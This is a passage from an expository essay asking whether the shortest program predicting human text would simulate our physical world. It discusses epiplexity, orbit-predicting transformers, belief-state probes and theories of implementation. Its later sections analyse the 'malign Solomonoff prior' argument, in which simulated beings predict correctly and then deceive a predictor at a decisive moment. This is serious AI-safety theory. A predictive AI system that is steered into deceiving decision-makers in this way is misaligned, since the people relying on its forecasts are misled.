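| Approximate simulation of the Earth's atoms | 1.4 × 10^85 | 283 |
| Universe on a quantum computer, Lloyd's lower bound | 10^120 | 399 |
| Exact state of the universe on an ordinary computer | at least 2^(10^90) | at least 10^90 |

The penalty for simulating the Earth is only 200 bits larger than the penalty for training the language model. However, 1.4 × 10^85 operations are enough to simulate only one history, and computing the probability of a text requires summing over all possible histories. The number of histories doubles with every two-way chance event.

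A program can avoid the sum by running a single history that produces the corpus. A pseudorandom generator determines every chance event, and its starting value, or seed, is about as long as the residual bits it replaces. Finding the seed would take an extremely long time, but the only time Kt counts is the time to run the finished program.

The main drawback of an approximate simulation is inaccuracy, because even tiny errors in its probabilities add up over a long corpus. Errors in chemistry could be much worse. If water or proteins behaved slightly differently, people might never have evolved, and specifying a history that contained our corpus anyway could take an enormous number of bits. The simulation would also go wrong when a text reports results from a large quantum computer, because those results depend on many particles sharing one quantum state.

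Under Kt, speed matters much less than accuracy. Making a program a million times faster saves 20 bits. The best approximate world program would therefore be extremely slow, and it would simplify the physics only where exact calculation takes exponential time.

### What a time-limited observer can learn

A fixed limit on running time is much stricter than Kt. Finzi and colleagues use such a limit to define "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Among all programs that run within T steps, let P* be the one that minimises

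length of the program + average number of residual bits.

The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*. The average number of residual bits is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer. Each program must be able to generate samples and calculate the probability of any given text, both within the time limit. A world program that runs one history can generate a sample but cannot calculate the text's probability.

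Pseudorandom numbers show how much this definition differs from Kt. Suppose a secure generator stretches a random seed of 1,000 bits into a million bits. The output has a Kt length of little more than 1,000 bits plus the length of the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, such output has nearly maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. If Schmidhuber is right that the universe's randomness comes from a short generator, the ideal predictor would eventually discover that generator, but a time-limited predictor might have to treat its output as noise forever.

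One experiment by Finzi and colleagues closely resembles the choice between a text-level program and a world program. It uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A fixed rule computes each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 54, small patterns called gliders move along the row and collide. The researchers trained networks to predict the row's state after many steps. Some networks had to give the final row directly, while others could work through the rows in between.

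With little computing power, the direct networks gave the shorter total description. They seem to have learned rules about gliders and their collisions, and they learned more structure as computing power increased. Beyond a threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably found the short solution of applying rule 54 repeatedly.

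The shortest program for these data is therefore a simulation, but a network that lacks the computing power for it does better with a longer list of shortcuts. Knowledge of words, people and events could be a similar set of shortcuts for human text. But Finzi and colleagues consider the sudden drop unusual. For natural data and realistic amounts of computing power, they expect more computing to reveal more structure instead of a simple underlying rule.

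Human text also leaves out most of the state of the world, whereas these networks received the complete starting row. In another experiment, the researchers hid h of the 32 starting cells and used rule 30, which is much harder to predict. The computing power needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with h, as expected if the network had to try all 2^h combinations of the hidden cells. The ideal predictor can try every combination, but no real computer could do so for even a few hundred hidden bits.

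Finzi and colleagues also think the best time-limited model can probably be arbitrarily longer than the program that generated the data. If so, the size of large language models is not evidence that human text lacks a short world program. They estimate that text has higher epiplexity than images or video and that, with unlimited compute, its epiplexity grows as a power of the amount of text. But they base these estimates on the performance of a familiar kind of neural network, so the estimates don't cover every possible program.

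### Do language models approximate the ideal predictor?

A transformer with N parameters carries out about 2N operations for each token it reads, so one with 10^11 parameters carries out about 2 × 10^11, whether the text is a shopping list or a table of eclipses. Even the approximate simulation of the Earth would take about 10^60 times as many operations as the entire training of Llama 3 70B. A language model therefore cannot be a world program, though it may contain laws of physics and use them in short calculations.

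Some theorists nevertheless claim that language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They argue that training searches for short programs because it reduces the number of bits needed to encode the text, so predicting the next token is approximate Solomonoff induction. But training usually adjusts the weights of a fixed-size network. This reduces the bits needed to encode the text given the network, without comparing the lengths of different programs, and it can't find programs that take more steps than the network can perform. Sterkenburg's objection also applies, since any computable method approximates Solomonoff's predictor for a suitable choice of machine and limits.

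A trained language model can pick up a pattern in an unfamiliar sequence without any change to its weights. In an informal experiment, a theoretical computer scientist ran random programs on a small universal machine and had GPT-2 models, trained only on ordinary text, predict the output. On 10,000 sequences of zeros and ones, the GPT-2 models did much better than statistical models that count which symbols follow each context. A transformer trained specifically for this task did only slightly better than the GPT-2 models, but it had received about a tenth of the training used in the original research.

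Larger GPT-2 models did not consistently outperform smaller ones, which is surprising if larger models approximate Solomonoff induction more closely. The experimenter concluded that the models might be approximating Solomonoff induction or doing something else that happens to work on these sequences.

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, trained transformers on random characters that had passed through randomly generated neural networks. The training data included no human text. The transformers still predicted all six kinds of test data, including natural language and computer code, better than chance. On some they also beat a model based on the frequencies of short character sequences, and larger transformers did better. Such training can teach general habits of prediction, such as assigning higher probability to characters that were common earlier in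 the sequence.

In Bloem's theory, a restricted class of programs, such as those that run in polynomial time, has a mixture that predicts as well as any member of the class, up to a constant number of bits. A trained network could approximate such a mixture for a class of fast programs. But this guarantee doesn't cover programs outside the class, and any class fast enough for a real network excludes the world program.

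### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts a physical system also learns its laws. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on about 20 billion tokens of these data, and it learned to predict the next position.

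The transformer predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the data. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

The researchers then trained the network a little further on new tasks to find out what it would generalise from. In one test, they used 100 small sets of examples whose answers depended only on the positions, velocities and masses in a solar system. A network that generalised from these quantities should give similar answers for physically similar systems. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for very similar ones.

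The network also failed to learn Newton's law of gravitation. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. After the network was trained further on examples of the force, a program searched for a formula that fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the program instead used answers from an "oracle", a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law in all five cases.

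The comparison favours the oracle because it received the masses directly, while the transformer received only positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by giving the network two values of the force from each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but its answers led to a false law too.

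Another reason for caution is that accurate prediction of these orbits doesn't require a concept of force. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other and calculated their paths from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A short program that solves this equation could reproduce the data without computing a force.

Vafa and colleagues found a different kind of shortcut in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. These networks almost always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. Such a network seems to group boards that allow the same next moves. An ideal predictor would have to distinguish these boards, since they usually allow different moves later in the game.

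The researchers also tested the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five solar systems. They gave the models ten values of the force for each system and asked for the rest, without explaining what the numbers were. Most answers were poor. The test was small and used models from 2025, so it doesn't show how newer models would do.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit network's failure to the way it received the data. The 7,000 bins start out as unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn which ones are next to each other. In the trained network, the best linear formula for reading a coordinate from the symbol's internal representation had an R² of only about 0.86, which is a serious problem when the law to be learned depends on distance.

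When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and included some noise in the training data, their networks learned coherent laws. Networks trained on the same orbits learned different laws depending on how many earlier positions they could use. Those that could use many fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. Networks limited to the most recent positions computed something like Newton's force, because the last two positions are enough to determine the next one if the time between them is short.

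*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises a further problem. Adapting a network to a new task can damage the physics it has already learned. Vafa and colleagues' tests depend on such adaptation, so they might underestimate what the original network had learned.

### Networks that recover hidden states

Some of the best evidence that networks recover the process behind their data comes from artificial sequences. In these, a hidden process moves at random between a few states and emits symbols that depend on the state. An ideal observer who knows the rules can calculate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. This set of probabilities is the observer's belief state, and it contains all the information in the past symbols that helps predict future ones.

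In one experiment in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a linear formula could recover the correct belief states from a trained transformer's internal activity with an R² of at least 0.998. But R² was already at least 0.83 before training. A large random network preserves much of the information in its input, so a high R² alone is weak evidence of learning. The improvement is better evidence, because training reduced the unexplained share of the variation from as much as 17% to 0.2% or less.

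Other experiments found that networks also reproduce some of the hidden process's structure. According to *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), if the process consists of independent parts, a transformer represents each part separately, even when it has room to represent every combination. A world program would store separate objects in a similar way. In a more realistic test, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used texts whose wording depended on a hidden variable with eight states. The network's internal activity contained a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief state.

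Nobody has a list of the correct hidden states for ordinary human text to compare with a network's internal states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as the reason similar patterns in language models don't yet confirm that the models track such states. The artificial processes are also small enough to calculate exactly. An ideal observer of the physical world would need probabilities for more possible states than any network could store individually.

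The successes and failures of trained networks are weak evidence about which program is shortest for human text. The ideal predictor would learn the source of the orbit data far better than the transformer did. If the program that generated the data is 10,000 bits long, Solomonoff's bound limits the expected total squared error to about 6,900 over 20 billion tokens. But the orbit data are an unusually easy case for a simulation, because the only bridge rule is to round positions to the nearest bin, and the program doesn't have to locate a writer.

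A trained network's result, like a compression total, gives only an upper bound on how many bits a text-level program needs. A bad result might mean only that training failed to find a better program, so experiments with networks cannot show that the world program is shorter.

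## Would the simulated world be ours?

Even if the shortest description of the corpus is a world program, its calculation must still count as a simulation, and the simulated world must be ours rather than another that contains the same text. A world program computes a physical history by definition, but a real program would be an unlabelled string of bits, and somebody would have to decide whether running it computes a physical history.

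### Can a counter simulate the universe?

Two philosophers gave reasons to think such decisions are arbitrary. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. His proof assumes that an object such as a rock is never in exactly the same state twice. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through states r1, r2, r3 and r4. If A stands for "r1 or r3" and B for "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does. John Searle claimed that the wall behind his back was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules must match the steps of the program.

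The same trick can turn almost any program into a world program. For example, a program that only counts 1, 2, 3 and so on runs through all of history if each number t stands for the state of the universe t units of Planck time after the big bang. But the table that links numbers to states has to contain that whole history, and the counter adds nothing to it. Similarly, the string of all binary numbers contains the corpus, but the address of the corpus in that string contains all the information.

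The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping must also be right about what would have happened in other circumstances. A real word processor would have shown a different letter if somebody had pressed a different key, and the mapping onto the wall doesn't cover that case. Chalmers found this requirement still too weak. A clock with an adjustable dial can satisfy it for every machine that receives no input, because different dial settings can stand for different starting states. He therefore required each part of the machine's state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and these parts to affect each other as the machine's rules specify.

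We could apply this test to a program by pausing the reference machine, changing some of its memory and letting it continue. If the program simulates the solar system, some bits in its memory should represent the Moon. Changing them to move the Moon one degree along its orbit should change the eclipses and tides that the program then computes. The counter fails this test because none of its numbers stands for the same universe with only the Moon moved. A hybrid program with a planetary routine passes the test for the Moon but fails it for the astronomer who writes about the Moon, so a program can simulate some parts of the world and not others.

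### Programs with unreadable steps

The shortest program may be very hard to test in this way. If one routine can help compute both orbits and table layouts, using it for both saves bits, even if nobody can then tell which steps belong to physics. The program might also store positions in scrambled form, so that no separate group of bits represents the Moon. A suitable mapping could still exist, but with a long enough mapping, we could interpret any calculation as a simulation of anything.

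We should also count the bits in the mapping. Suppose a 10,000-bit rule converts the machine's memory into the positions of particles at a billion steps, and still gives the right results after we change something. The rule is far too short to contain the history, so the history must be in the calculation. If the rule needed another thousand bits for every step, the rule itself would contain the history, like the table for the counter.

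Some programs might use physics without computing any history. Kepler's equation gives a planet's position on any date without computing the positions in between. A program can also calculate that a particular record of 1,000 photon measurements, each with two equally likely outcomes, has a probability of 2^(−1000) without simulating the photons. If a program could calculate the probability of the whole corpus by such shortcuts, it would contain laws of physics, but no step in its calculation would correspond to a moment in the world, so it would not be a world program in the sense used here. Nobody knows of such shortcuts for human history, and they seem unlikely for anything that depends on the weather.

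Other programs compute too many histories. A program that runs all possible programs in rotation simulates our world along with every other computable world, and it could pass Chalmers's test for each of them. But if it takes the corpus from one of the text-level programs it runs, the simulated worlds have no effect on the output. The test must therefore also require that changes in the simulated world change the text, so that moving the simulated Moon, for example, changes the tide tables the program prints.

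### Worlds that no text can tell apart

A program that passes this test could still simulate a world with different laws or a different past. The mirror image of our world is an extreme case. The weak nuclear force distinguishes left from right, but a program can reverse that law along with everything else. People in the mirrored world write the same texts, and the program is about as long as the original. Many people would say that it describes the same world in different coordinates, so this case is a weak objection to calling the simulated world ours.

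Other differences are harder to dismiss, such as an electron mass that differs from the true one in the 40th decimal place, or a universe that is empty beyond the part we can observe. If two such worlds give the same probability to the corpus and to every continuation of it, more text can never separate them. The shorter program keeps more weight, but if the difference in length is small, another reference machine could make the other program shorter, so the extra weight is weak evidence about which world is real. Worlds that give even slightly different probabilities are much easier to separate, because the less accurate one loses more bits as the text grows.

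Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, complete with old books and false memories. No text can refute this, but the universal predictor gives it less weight because a program for such a world needs extra information. The program could list the books, but then it would have to describe the rest of the world as well as the corpus. Or it could first compute the history that would have produced the books, which makes it an ordinary world program with a few more bits to specify the late start.

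Even if it has the right physical laws, a program that adds up all the histories leading to the corpus does not identify which one is ours. If nothing in the corpus depends on whether it rained in a certain village on a certain day in 1204, the program includes histories with rain and histories without it. A predictor could at most learn from text a distribution over histories that share our recorded past. It seems reasonable to call this a model of our world, since historians face the same limit.

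### Starting from the observer

So far we have assumed that a real world exists for the simulation to match. In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) instead starts from prediction and tries to derive the appearance of a world. He represents an observer's state as a finite string of bits encoding their memories, conscious or not, and their current observations. His single postulate is that universal induction determines the chances of what the observer sees next. The chance of moving from state x to state y depends only on x and y, and it is larger if y is easier to compress given x.

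Müller's probabilities are real chances, not beliefs. An insect that crawls over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it can't believe anything. He also avoids choosing a single programming language by using a family of distributions that agree in the long run.

Something like a world follows from the postulate, although the postulate doesn't mention one. Drawing observations from the universal mixture is roughly like choosing a computable process at random, with simple ones more likely, and running it. As observations accumulate, the mixture's probabilities for the next one approach those of the chosen process. To the observer, there appears to be an external world with simple, probabilistic laws.

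Different observers can also come to share a world. Suppose Alice's observations follow a process that contains another observer, Bob. The process gives probabilities for what Bob will see, and by the postulate, so does Bob's own state. Müller proves that under certain conditions these two sets of probabilities agree in the long run. He also describes extreme cases in which they differ, and calls Bob a "probabilistic zombie" in those cases.

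The proofs apply to a simplified model in which an observer's state only gains bits, so observers never forget anything. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) therefore calls it premature to claim that the theory has derived the complete physical world we observe. The corpus fits the simplified model better than a person does, because writers keep adding to it and, by definition, it contains everything added earlier.

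If we treat the corpus as an observer, however, Müller's theorem only guarantees that the corpus will seem to come from some computable process. That process could be a text-level program, so the theorem does not favour the world program. But Müller assumes no independent world behind the process, and this changes what it means for a simulated world to be ours. On this assumption, a program that assigns the right probabilities to all future observations cannot be simulating the wrong world.

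Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, applies the theory to Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance from the random motion of particles, with false memories. In some models of the universe, they far outnumber ordinary brains. Müller concludes that you should never bet on being one, however many there are. Hard disks containing the corpus could form by chance in the same way, but they would be as useless to a world program as the string of all binary numbers, because specifying a correct disk would take about as many bits as the corpus.

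### Another universe that prints our text

The shortest program might instead simulate a universe with different laws, whose inhabitants deliberately output our text. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that programs that simulate such universes may hold much of the universal predictor's weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument in detail.

Xu compares four programs that predict what a person will type. One simulates the person and their surroundings, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe may well take the fewest bits of these three, because its starting state is simpler than a description of the Earth or a person. But the third program also needs a rule for finding the person's typing in the simulation, and that rule is probably very complicated. The fourth program simulates a different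 universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and prints what they report.

An invented programming language shows how such a detour can save bits. The language works like Python, except that every letter of code must appear ten times in a row. Text in quotation marks is exempt, and the command "exec" runs such text as ordinary Python. A program with 1,000 letters of code would need 10,000 letters if written directly but only 1,040 with "exec", so nearly all of the shortest programs use the detour.

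Christiano's argument has these steps:

1. Some very short programs compute universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. These beings discover that their laws are simple, so programs that run their universe have considerable weight in any universal predictor.
3. They work out which features of their universe a short program would be most likely to read as output, and they take control of some of them.
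4. They simulate other universes and look for people who base important decisions on a universal predictor. They then write the data that those people have observed into the features they control.
5. Programs that read these features have predicted the data correctly so far, so they keep their weight. At a decisive moment, the beings write something false to influence the decision.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using a simple universe, Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written the rules in as few as 6 bytes, and a friend of Xu's estimates that the rules contain about 4 bytes of information. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals, then rounds the total to about 16 bytes and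 gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu notes that a pattern of 10 cells can grow forever and one of 12 cells can copy itself in a related game. Neither fact shows that intelligent life would evolve from a pattern that fits in an eight-by-eight square. But even the top of Xu's range is only half of Hutter's lower guess for the laws of our universe.

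Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then deceives does not have to be longer than one that always predicts correctly, because it does not have to contain an instruction to deceive. It only runs the laws of its universe, and the deception follows from what the inhabitants want.

### Where the detour saves bits

The detour can be compared with the fixed part of the world program, which is assumed to take 200,000 bits, including about 66,000 for the laws. The table uses the top of Xu's range and rough assumptions about the rest. It omits residual bits because the beings cannot predict our chance events either, so the detour needs at least as many of those bits as the world program does.

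| What the program has to specify | Direct simulation (bits) | Through another universe (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The universe it runs | 66,000 | 8,000 |
| How to read the output | 134,000 | 127 |
| Our laws, among all those the beings might simulate | – | 66,000 |
| Our corpus, among a quadrillion texts | – | 50 |
| That the beings act, if they do so in 1% of cases | – | 7 |
| Total | 200,000 | 74,184 |

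Simulating a simpler universe instead of ours saves almost none of the bits needed to specify our laws. The beings in it can discover our laws by running many universes, but they still have to print our text rather than text from somewhere else. If they choose a universe at random, favouring short laws, the probability of choosing ours is about 2^(−66,000). They can improve these odds by considering only universes worth influencing. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the predictor that favours the beings, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these restrictions save only 30 to 40 of the roughly 66,000 bits. The saving would be much greater if hardly any universe were worth influencing.

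Nearly all of the advantage comes from the bridge rule, which the program doesn't have to contain because the beings work it out themselves. They can study our disks, recognise a text, and copy it to a place that a very short rule can read.

One critic of the argument objects that a program could get the same advantage without relying on beings, by running many universes and searching them directly for data on which important decisions depend. The critic roughly guesses that specifying this search takes about 30 bits, while specifying beings who succeed at manipulation takes about 96. Defenders reply that a signal designed to be found is easier to define than an important decision. Neither side has written such a program.

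If a direct search is possible at anything near that length, the honest world program could also use it to find the corpus in our universe. Its bridge rule would then be much shorter than 134,000 bits, so the estimate of 200,000 would be too high. The program would also be much more likely to be shorter than text-level programs.

Wyeth (2025) explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* why the beings have an advantage. A universal predictor does not assume that it runs on a computer. Under its assumptions, its data could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so a program needs bits to specify a source that matters to somebody. Beings who want to influence decisions look only at such sources.

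Wyeth also quotes Wei Dai's version of the argument, in which the other universe has the same laws as ours but a different starting state. Its inhabitants have colonised it and run a trillion physical reconstructions of our planet. The laws take the same number of bits in both programs. If each reconstruction is about as easy to find as the original planet, it has about the same weight, so together the reconstructions have an advantage of about 40 bits. The predictor then gives most of its weight to a world with our physics and a copy of our history, at least until somebody interferes.

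Wyeth accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but lists many conditions the other universe must meet. Intelligent life has to evolve there without special instructions, and probably early, because specifying a very late time may take too many bits. The beings need enormous computing power and a strong interest in universes they can never visit. Wyeth guesses that the universal predictor is probably not malign in practice.

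### What the inhabitants cannot see

The beings also have to choose what to write without ever seeing the program's output. A program's rule for printing is separate from the laws of the universe it simulates, and nothing in that universe changes when the program prints a character. For every program that prints 1 after a certain event, another of the same length prints 0. The critic imagines beings who know everything about their machine except what it prints in each of 80 situations. If it can print 0, 1 or nothing each time, there are 3^80 possibilities, and a correct guess supplies about 127 bits of information. According to the critic, beings who believe they exist only because their world's output matches somebody's data should therefore carry on as usual, since any interference might spoil the match.

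This objection is right that a correct guess takes bits, and the table includes 127 bits for it. But the beings don't have to know their guess is right. They write our corpus in a form that some short rule would read correctly, and programs with other rules print something else, so they are no longer candidates. The surviving program has to specify the matching rule, which could take far fewer bits than specifying a rule that reads our disks. The beings can also write in many places at once. The designers of our own computers knew no more about the printing rule than these beings do, and they weren't trying to satisfy it.

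It is less certain that the beings can control a simple enough feature. In the Game of Life, the simplest rule might read one cell from the first step, long before anybody has evolved to control it. Xu reports Christiano's answer that a program for a person's typing must also skip a long time before the typing begins. A large number can take very few bits to specify, so the delay may not matter much. A rule that reads a cell at every step may also leave the beings no time to change it. They would then have to use the simplest feature they could control, which might take many more bits to specify.

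### Influencing a predictor that nobody can run

Another objection is about computing power. The beings are supposed to find people who use a universal predictor and simulate what they do with it. But the predictor is uncomputable, so beings in a computable universe could only simulate people who use an approximation of it. A practical approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that must run an entire universe before printing its first character is extremely slow. So although the beings would have influence over the ideal predictor, which nobody uses, they would have hardly any over the practical approximations.

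A mild preference for speed would not exclude them, because the Kt penalty for simulating a universe is only a few hundred bits, far less than the difference of about 126,000 bits in the table. A strict time limit would exclude the beings along with every other world program.

Defenders also answer that one can influence a process without being able to reproduce it. An expert who advises a government alongside nine others can guess which arguments will persuade its officials without building a copy of the government. This is plausible for governments, but nobody has shown that beings inside one of the predictor's own programs could reason about the predictor well enough to influence it. The objection mainly weakens these beings' motive to print human text. Short programs for simple universes would exist even if nobody in those universes had that motive.

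The beings also could not make the universal predictor wrong very often, because Solomonoff's bound on its total error holds whatever other programs the mixture contains. Wyeth adds that the moments when the beings might intervene must be easy to specify, so they become rarer as the data grow. But the beings' universe could hold most of the predictor's weight for a long time while the predictor's forecasts remained excellent.

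### A simulation inside the simulation

If such a program were the shortest, it would be a world program, because it derives its characters from a physical history. Whether it also modelled our world would depend on how the beings obtained the text. If they obtained it by running a full simulation of our universe on their computers, that simulation would pass Chalmers's test, because moving the simulated Moon would change the tide tables that the program prints.

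The beings might prefer a method that takes less computation. Xu points out that running time matters to them, though not to the predictor, because they could use their computers for other things. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, treats the argument as a version of the idea that we may be living in a computer simulation. His simulators can save resources by simulating only a predictor and its observations. In his story, a farmer complains about a decision that the predictor caused, and the predictor replies that the farmer doesn't exist outside that one sentence. The equivalent for human text would be a language model that writes people's sentences without anyone simulating the people. The shortest program would then contain a physical universe, its inhabitants and their computers, but not our Moon or the people who wrote our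 text.

This approach would save bits only if the beings' language model wasted less than about one bit per eight million characters, because their advantage in the table is about 126,000 bits and the corpus has 10^12 characters. If no text-level model can be that accurate, the beings have to simulate our world in detail, so the predictor models it after all. If a text-level model can be that accurate, a program that uses one directly might print the corpus in fewer bits without simulating a universe.
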